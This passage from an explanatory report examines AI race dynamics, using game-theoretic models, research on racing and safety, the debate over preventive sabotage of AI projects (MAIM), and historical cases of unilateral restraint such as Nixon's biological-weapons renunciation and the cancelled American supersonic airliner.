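So far, the evidence that export controls delay China is stronger than the evidence that they speed up its chip industry. China has a large shortage of computing power, which already limits how many customers its AI developers can serve. The argument that controls speed up its chip industry rests mostly on forecasts for the end of the decade or later. A government that expects AI to become decisive before 2030 might accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s in exchange for a few years' delay. That trade is less attractive to a government that expects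 a long competition over whose chips and models the rest of the world uses.

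## Why states race: the incentives in a simple game

A government that restricts chip exports is trying to slow its rival. It also has to decide how fast to go itself, and the best pace depends on what the rival will do. Advocates of racing usually assume that the rival will race whatever anyone else does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps show when that would be in the rival's interest.

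### A worked example

Suppose two equally capable states are trying to build superintelligence. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets L. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, gives both states −1. If both pause, each gets 0.6, because they avoid the danger but delay the benefits.

If only one state races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability r. The racing state's expected payoff is (1 − r) − r, and the pausing state's is (1 − r)L − r. If both race, each is equally likely to win and the probability of catastrophe is 0.3, so each expects 0.7(1 + L)/2 − 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

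L is the loser's payoff as a fraction of the winner's, so the lower L is, the more a state has to fear from losing. At L = 0 the winner takes everything. At L = 0.5 the loser gets half as much as the winner, so the first-mover advantage is smaller.

| | Race while the other pauses | Both pause | Pause while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** (L = 0, r = 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
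| **Chicken** (L = 0.5, r = 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| **Stag hunt** (L = 0.5, r = 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.225 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 0.8 rather than 0.6 if the other holds back, and 0.05 rather than −0.1 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 0.05, although both would have got 0.6 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this as the game that advocates of racing have in mind, but dispute that it is the right one. They also note that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

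In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each state would like to race alone, but if its rival races, it does better by pausing (0.35) than by racing too (0.225). A government can win by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what. If both governments try this and neither gives way, both get their worst result.

In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a deer if they all cooperate, but each may go after a hare if he doubts the others. A race works the same way if racing alone is so dangerous that a state prefers to pause when its rival does, but still races when it expects the rival to race. With the payoffs in the table, a state should pause if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to pause. If the loser got nothing, the state would have to be more than 75 percent sure.

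The size of the first-mover advantage and the danger of racing alone therefore determine which game the states are playing. A state gains by racing against a pausing rival only if r is below 0.2. When r is 0.25 and L is above 0.75, each state does better to pause whatever its rival does, so the two don't need an agreement. The claim that rivals will race whatever we do is true only in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, a rival that is sure we will race does better to pause, and in a stag hunt it races only if it doubts that we will pause.

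The type of game also depends on the value of a mutual pause. If it were 0.85 instead of 0.6, the prisoner's dilemma in the table would become a stag hunt. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger and see the results.

Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose the loser gets nothing, and one state thinks r is 0.1 while the other thinks it is 0.25. The less worried state races regardless. The more worried state would pause if it could trust its rival to pause, but it can't, so it races too.

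### When a shared danger stops nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that two states may race towards something that could destroy them both because a catastrophe that hits everyone cancels out when each state compares its options. In the worked example, this happens if r is 0.3, which makes one racer as dangerous as two. A state whose rival is racing then faces the same 30 percent risk whether or not it races, but racing gives it a chance of winning.

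The argument applies only when the rival is already racing and a second racer adds no danger. Even at r = 0.3, both states would prefer to pause together, since racing alone would bring 0.4 instead of the 0.6 from a joint pause. Shared danger has sometimes held states back. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, some scholars think states have rarely used biological weapons partly because the user is quite likely to get infected.

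### The case that racing erodes safety

The worked example assumes that two racers are at least as dangerous as one. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect more danger from two. Building AGI is faster and easier without making it safe, so a race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. Racing states are less likely to work together on safety. They also keep more secrets, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

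The least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even careful developers may cut corners if they think a reckless one could gain a decisive advantage.

Leopold Aschenbrenner sees the same danger as a reason to race. He argues that a country well ahead could use some of its lead to work on safety, while one only just ahead could not. Rendall and colleagues answer that the Trump administration has shown little concern for making superintelligence safe, and that China might not stand by while the United States pulled ahead. A lead gives a country time, but the country has to choose to use it for safety, and its rival's racing may have shortened the lead.

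Their argument rests on reasoning and other scholars' work, not on measurements of how racing changes safety. A little experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 172 pairs of people played a racing game. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely for more money. Unsafe moves raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

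The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that people who disliked risk would play more safely. The data supported neither prediction. In analyses they had not planned in advance, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind. This fits the idea that recklessness spreads in a race. But players risked a setback only to themselves, whereas losing control of an AI could harm everyone.

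*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 role-playing games in which players acted as governments and technology companies. The companies usually stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. This is weaker evidence, because the organisers designed the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

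### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman developed an early formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and many later researchers have built on it. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value a team places on a rival's safe victory depends on how hostile the teams are.

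Suppose two teams each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and any capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Now suppose that both teams can see both capabilities, and one is 0.2 ahead. If the leader kept its safety at 0.5, the other team could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.3. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, the highest level at which the other team can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

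A leader more than 0.5 ahead could be safer than it was before it knew the teams' capabilities, but the gap is that large only a quarter of the time. On average, letting the teams see each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. Adding a third team also raises it to 67 percent, even if nobody knows anyone's capability. *Racing to the precipice* concludes more generally that more teams and more hostility can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

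The model partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution, but it does not support racing when the two sides are close.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the effects of information further in *Information Hazards in AI Races* and in a later journal article. They also assume a trade-off between safety and performance, but in their model a small lead in performance makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it. They compare races in which nobody knows the players' capabilities, each player knows only its own, or everyone knows them all. They found that players who discover they are close cut corners to win, while players who discover they are far apart can relax. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads in performance have a large effect on who wins.

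This is worrying for the United States and China if they are only months apart. But in both models each side chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot use what it learns to check whether a rival is keeping a promise.

### When a moratorium would serve a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two self-interested states would both pause developing superintelligence. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow the harm from losing control to be greater than the benefit of winning. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control is C. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is completely safe but less likely to win. The other variables are how far apart the states are, how large the winner's advantage is, and how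 uncertain the outcome is.

By the paper's formulas, two equally capable states would behave as follows.

| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When C is between the two values, the states are in a stag hunt, and whether they pause depends on trust. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to reach. So does greater uncertainty about whether the faster state will win, because a state then gains less by racing.

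The results change if one state is well ahead. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both states did the same thing. The leader would pause even if the other state raced, because it would still win about 81 percent of the time, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 15 percent to about 3 percent. The other state would keep racing unless C was above about 3.9.

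Roussel and colleagues understate what states would give up under a real ban. In their model, two states that pause still compete, and one of them eventually wins safely, whereas under a lasting ban neither would get the prize. They also argue that governments and the public increasingly see losing control as very harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Much of their evidence is about American opinion and Western institutions, so we can infer little from it about what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

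### Slowing down together, and cheating in secret

States and companies choose repeatedly. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each chooses a speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed that neither controls. The companies face no risk while the more capable one is level with or behind safety research. Once it gets ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

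Suppose safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, and any AI ahead of it carries the same risk. Each unit of capability makes a company's own profits grow at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each company's profits grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time. If the risk of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, the extra growth is worth the risk to them, and they cannot sustain a slower pace.

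If the risk is above 1, nonstop racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by holding back for a while even if its rival never did. If the risk is between 0.5 and 1, the companies could settle into either nonstop racing or a slower pace, as in a stag hunt. Both prefer the slower pace, and each can keep to it because it knows that if it sped up, the other would race from then on.

That threat works only if a company quickly finds out that its rival has cheated. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company can see its rival's models only after a delay, when the rival releases them. A company that cheats can build a lead in capability during the delay and keep it after the rival responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, companies can sustain the slower pace with a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time if the risk is 0.9, but only about 0.09 if the risk is 0.6.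 Such delays already occur. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track models inside the companies. In their model, companies can respond to what they see, so openness deters cheating, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge increases the danger. Openness is therefore most useful when the two sides already have some understanding to slow down. Without one, it may just show them how close the race is.

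### Does more competition make AI safer?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more companies join the race, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe is higher.

More surprisingly, they found that when there are few companies, giving each of them more resources can reduce the risk, because the companies spend some of the extra on safety. Above a critical number of companies, more resources increase the risk. In these crowded races, companies keep going even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They do this "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would affect them whether they took part or not,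 so they might as well try to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that each AI company races harder when there are more of them, and estimated how much a common rule would help. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one rule set the share of computing power that all three could use to make AI more capable, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be about 4 percent.

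The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between policies is more useful. Making every company spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, five times the assumed share, would reduce the risk only to about 54 percent, because the companies would still be racing.

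Gan expects rivals to slow down somewhat if one company does, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies, because the others slow only part of the way. If every company immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, since no company could get ahead. Publishing goes further than letting rivals see who is winning, because it removes the lead. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

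*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about competition. In Tsoy's model, one company supplies a language model and several others build products with it. Competition generally makes the product companies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its investment.

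Tsoy considers harms such as toxic output, misinformation and misuse. Customers who dislike a chatbot's abusive answers can switch to a safer product, so a company can win customers by being safer. In the AGI models, the first company to reach AGI gets the reward, safety work slows a company down, and a catastrophe hurts careful and careless companies alike. Competition can therefore make today's products safer while making the race to AGI more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful companies, so pressure to release quickly can also weaken the incentive to make products safer.

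### From companies to states

Most of these recent models are about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In both cases, a player gains by being first and bears only part of the danger it creates, but the payoffs differ. A company that loses can usually sell something else or merge with the winner, whereas a state may fear that its rival will dominate it. This lowers L and makes racing more attractive. But a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model costs a company only its future profits, while a government that cares about its citizens has far more to lose. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

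A common rule is also harder to impose on states than on companies. A government can bind all the companies in its territory, but nobody has that authority over both Washington and Beijing. An American rule would achieve more than a single company's restraint because it would bind several of the leading developers at once, but Chinese developers could still race.

States are probably worse than companies at seeing what their rivals are doing. Companies eventually release their models to make money, but a government can keep a military system secret for years. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about delays, this secrecy makes mutual restraint harder. They also find that patient players are more likely to slow down. A president who faces an election in two years may care less about a danger ten years away than the country as a whole should.

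*International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states directly and examines how a state's position in the race and the cost of safety affect its willingness to cut corners. A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that repeating the game makes them compete harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the ability to respond over time can instead restrain the players. Unlike the models of companies, the RAND paper includes the possibility that a state attacks its rival.

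## Preventive attack and sabotage against a state about to pull ahead

A state that is losing a technology race can try to stop the leader by force. A preventive attack is meant to keep a rival from becoming stronger, even if the rival has no current plans to attack anyone. Sabotage can serve the same purpose without open war. Using force may seem strange, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided.

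### The commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a bargain that both prefer to war. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate them. The second is a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

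Suppose two states dispute a region that will yield 100 in total, 20 before the rising state's new technology is ready and 80 afterwards. If the declining state fights now, it has a 60 percent chance of winning the whole region and each side loses 10 in the war, so it can expect 50. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 20 percent. The rising state can offer it the full 20 today, but later will need to give up only 6 (20 percent of 80, minus the 10 lost in war) to keep its weakened rival from fighting. The declining state can count on only 26 from peace, less than the 50 it expects from war, so it fights now.

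War leaves both states worse off than any deal that gives the declining state between 50 and 70, but the rising state cannot bind itself to such a deal. Small changes to the example make peace possible.

| Change to the example | Value of war now | Most the declining state can count on from peace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 26 |
| Its chance of winning falls only to 55 percent | 50 | 54 |
| The region yields 60 before the shift and 40 after it | 50 | 60 |
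| War costs each side 50 | 10 | 20 |

A preventive attack makes sense only if the shift in power is large and fast, and if force can stop it without unacceptable harm to the attacker. The declining state must also foresee the shift early enough to act.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro think this explanation is incomplete. A state usually chooses whether to develop a new weapon, and it does better not to start if its rival can see the work and would attack to stop it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports their argument that preventive wars come from uncertainty and can happen even when the supposedly rising state isn't developing a weapon. Their main example is the Iraq War of 2003, which the United States began in the mistaken belief that Iraq had a nuclear programme.

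### Three nuclear programmes

After 1945, some prominent people in the West wanted to confront the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear arsenal. They included the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons. In August 1950 the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace. Days later, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. President Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast.

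American officials foresaw a large shift in power. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. But the paper, like the Joint Chiefs' committee in 1949, expressed doubt that atomic attacks would defeat the Soviet Union. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

By 1954 the United States had far more bombs, and a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the idea of provoking a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. President Eisenhower, who had privately wondered about preventive war, ruled it out. By then the Soviet Union could have retaliated by destroying some American or European cities. In earlier years, when the Soviet Union was least able to retaliate, the United States had too few bombs to defeat it.

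China's programme looked easier to stop. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. The following spring, a State Department study argued that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the military balance, and that an attack might miss facilities the Americans had not found. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack, and China tested one a month later.

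The State Department was right to doubt how much the Americans knew. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so destroying the suspected plutonium reactor would not have prevented the test. The attack never came, though, mainly because the expected shift in power was small. The United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and a war with China would have harmed it much more than a small Chinese arsenal would.

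On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The Israelis knew exactly where the reactor was and could destroy it in a single raid. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and was already at war with Iran.

Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so the raid closed off one possible route to a bomb, but it may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb at all. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have made secret production difficult. The raid also gave Iraq a stronger motive to build a bomb and a reason to hide the work. Saddam Hussein's government then began a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

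### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to face the same temptation over superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters states from bidding for AI dominance. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think rivals would feel threatened because the leading state might use its superintelligence to dominate them, or might fail to control it and so endanger everyone.

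Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the proposal's forecast from its advice. The forecast is that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. The advice is to make this sabotage less dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, want governments to discuss which projects they would not tolerate and to set out a ladder of responses from mild to severe. They also want governments to avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and eventually to let others verify what they are doing.

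The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power deters attack because it could still destroy the attacker afterwards. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival finishes the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to do so.

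If Debs and Monteiro are right, deterrence of this kind could prevent both the dangerous project and the attack. But it works only if the rival can see the project and the state running it believes the threat, and critics doubt that either condition would hold.

### Objections and replies

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves step by step. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask when China should act if the United States gradually approaches superintelligence, since no single step may seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line where large numbers of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They add that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

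Even this red line is hard to locate, because research becomes automated by degrees. Anthropic puts the share of research led by Claude at 26 percent. A foreign government would have to decide whether to believe that figure and whether it is too high. It might also have to decide quickly. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, has argued that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines what else would have to change for the threat to deter anyone.

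Poor visibility could also lead a state to attack too early. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce it. Their reply is a good argument for inspections but a weaker one for the threats, because a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects will find it harder to ignore a false alarm.

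Data centres also differ from Osirak because a developer might spread its computing over many sites, put some of them underground, or rebuild after an attack. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. But Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's frontier projects depend on sites too large to hide easily, and that protecting them would take so much time and money that the developer would fall behind.

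Hendrycks and Khoja conclude from this that AI projects should stay vulnerable so that the threat remains credible, whereas Mazarr concludes that governments should disperse and protect them so that nobody is tempted to attack. Protection would probably make an attack less likely once it was complete, but while it was under way, a worried rival might decide it had to act before it lost the chance.

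The most serious objection is that an attack could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders knew this, they would not take a Chinese threat to attack seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state could begin with mild sabotage and escalate only if the rival continued. They also say that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression, and that governments will come to see it that way. This explains why the attacker might feel justified, but not why the country under attack would agree and hold back.

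It is also unclear why the threat of sabotage would make a determined state stop. The RAND critics pointed out that a state that gives up its programme loses what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might continue, but say the threat would still push them towards less dangerous methods and make them spend money on protection. That would be a useful delay, but much less than the name "mutual assured" suggests.

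### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the more reason the United States has to race to superintelligence, the more reason its rivals have to attack. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might risk a limited attack to stop it.

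They doubt all three ways the United States might escape this danger. If its rivals did not realise how important superintelligence is, they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. Keeping its progress secret would be very difficult with a project of this size. China might hold back if it thought it could win, but the race would then have to be very close, and the United States would not have the spare time that advocates hope to use for safety.

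Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If rivals can steal the leader's models, they can keep up, and the leader gains little by racing. If they cannot steal the models, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma.

Their argument applies to a race for superintelligence, not to every effort to stay ahead in AI. It holds only if the advantage would be decisive and the attack would stay limited. If Chinese leaders expected a strike on American data centres to end in nuclear war, they might do better to keep racing and hope that their own nuclear deterrent survived.

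The commitment problem also weakens the usual proposal for avoiding such an attack. Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would require China to trust an American promise of non-interference just as the United States was becoming strong enough to break it. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives China reason to worry. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments, but that would be little help if the attack came first.

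### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, work through three scenarios and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They consider how large the shift in power would be, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. RAND's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

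The danger therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe. The RAND researchers, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), say that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. These expectations are close to the first two premises of the argument for racing. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders have less reason to fear falling behind for good. Clark points out that telling politicians how powerful AI may become could make war more likely.

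Few leaders seem to think this way now. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip industry, more likely to end in war.

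Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. The attacks showed that data centres can be military targets, but they provide little evidence of whether a state would attack a nuclear power to stop an AI project.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is plausible, because a state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do and might be able to use it in the attack. A state without it would have to act on a forecast, against an opponent that might soon be much stronger. Israel, which had almost certainly built nuclear weapons by 1981, was protecting a regional monopoly when it bombed Osirak. A monopoly does not always lead to an attack, however. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until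 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. If Burdette and Demelash are right, there would still be a danger of war after one state gained AGI.

Other RAND researchers want to reduce the danger without threats of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whether or not the United States wins the race. Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he relies mainly on resilience and on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, as he expects. If it does, neither state should face the sudden loss of power that makes a preventive attack tempting. A quick arrival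 would make the temptation much stronger and leave governments less time to work out what is happening.

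## Can national rules survive competition with other states?

Most governments have to decide how strictly to regulate their own companies. Opponents of strict rules often argue that other countries will overtake any country that restrains itself. Four days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei (2026) accepts part of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls a full pause undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

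### Four premises

The argument from rivalry against regulation needs four premises:

1. The rule slows us down.
2. The rival does not slow down as well.
3. We lose more time than we are ahead by.
4. The lead matters.

Suppose a country is six months ahead of its rival and passes a rule that delays it by nine months. If the rival keeps going at the same speed, the country ends up three months behind. If the rule delays it by only four months, it is still two months ahead, and if both countries are delayed by nine months, the lead stays at six. The lead also doesn't change if the rule causes no delay, perhaps because it prevents accidents that would have held up the work anyway. And if the technology brings neither power nor wealth, the country can fall behind without much harm.

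A weaker version of the argument does not need the third premise, because a government may dislike seeing its lead shrink even if nobody overtakes it. That version shows only that the rule has a drawback, which the government must weigh against the benefit. If the technology is dangerous enough, the rule may be worth having even if all four premises are true.

People often take the first premise for granted. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, complained that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) answered in *Fortune* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. A rule can even protect a lead. A law requiring AI companies to secure their model weights would take them time and money to follow, but it would make their best work harder for a rival to steal.

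### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for any other country to do the same. The United States had been developing them since 1943. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons were much use, because they act slowly, depend on the weather and might infect the attacker's own troops. The United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation, and its research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

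The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. The treaty had no inspections, and a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat hid much of the work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its agents included smallpox, plague and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

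So the rival did not slow down, and it gained a huge lead in deployment. This did the United States very little harm in peacetime, because a country cannot frighten anyone with a weapon it denies having, but the effects in a major war could have been terrible. The United States ran that risk for almost twenty years without knowing how big it was.

The American decision held anyway. The armed forces had never relied on these weapons, and the country had destroyed its stocks and converted its factories. In 1980 the US government publicly questioned the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk, but over the following years it responded by spending more on defences against disease rather than resuming production of the weapons.

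The decision did not reassure the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote after defecting that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret. A country that wants its rival to follow its example needs a way to prove that it has stopped.

### The supersonic airliner, 1971

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the government would help pay for an American supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already working on Concorde, and the Soviet Union was planning the Tupolev Tu-144. Both aircraft had flown by March 1969, while Boeing, which had won the American contract, had not finished a prototype. American critics objected to the cost, the sonic boom, the noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Supporters warned that the country would lose its leadership in aviation. In March 1971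 both houses of Congress voted to stop the funding.

The US government lost most of the roughly one billion dollars it had spent, and thousands of people at Boeing and its suppliers lost their jobs. The countries that carried on did worse. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines, and the two governments never recovered the plane's development costs. The Soviet Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights. Boeing sold large numbers of its slower 747.

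Congress could not have been sure of this in 1971. But the United States also had some influence over the value of the rival's aircraft. In 1973 it banned civil supersonic flights over land, which left Concorde few American routes except those over the ocean. A country with a large market can apply its rules to foreign products as well as its own, which removes much of what a rival would gain by ignoring them.

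Europe eventually caught up with Boeing through Airbus, and the experience of building Concorde together may have helped. But Airbus did it with subsonic aircraft, which Congress had never stopped Boeing from making.

In both cases the fourth premise failed, because the rival gained little from its lead. The cases are weak evidence about AI, since governments most easily give up things they don't much want, and many American leaders want AI very much. The nuclear testing moratorium is a less encouraging precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Both governments relied on nuclear weapons for their security, and neither was willing to let the other improve them alone.

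### The gap if the leader slows down

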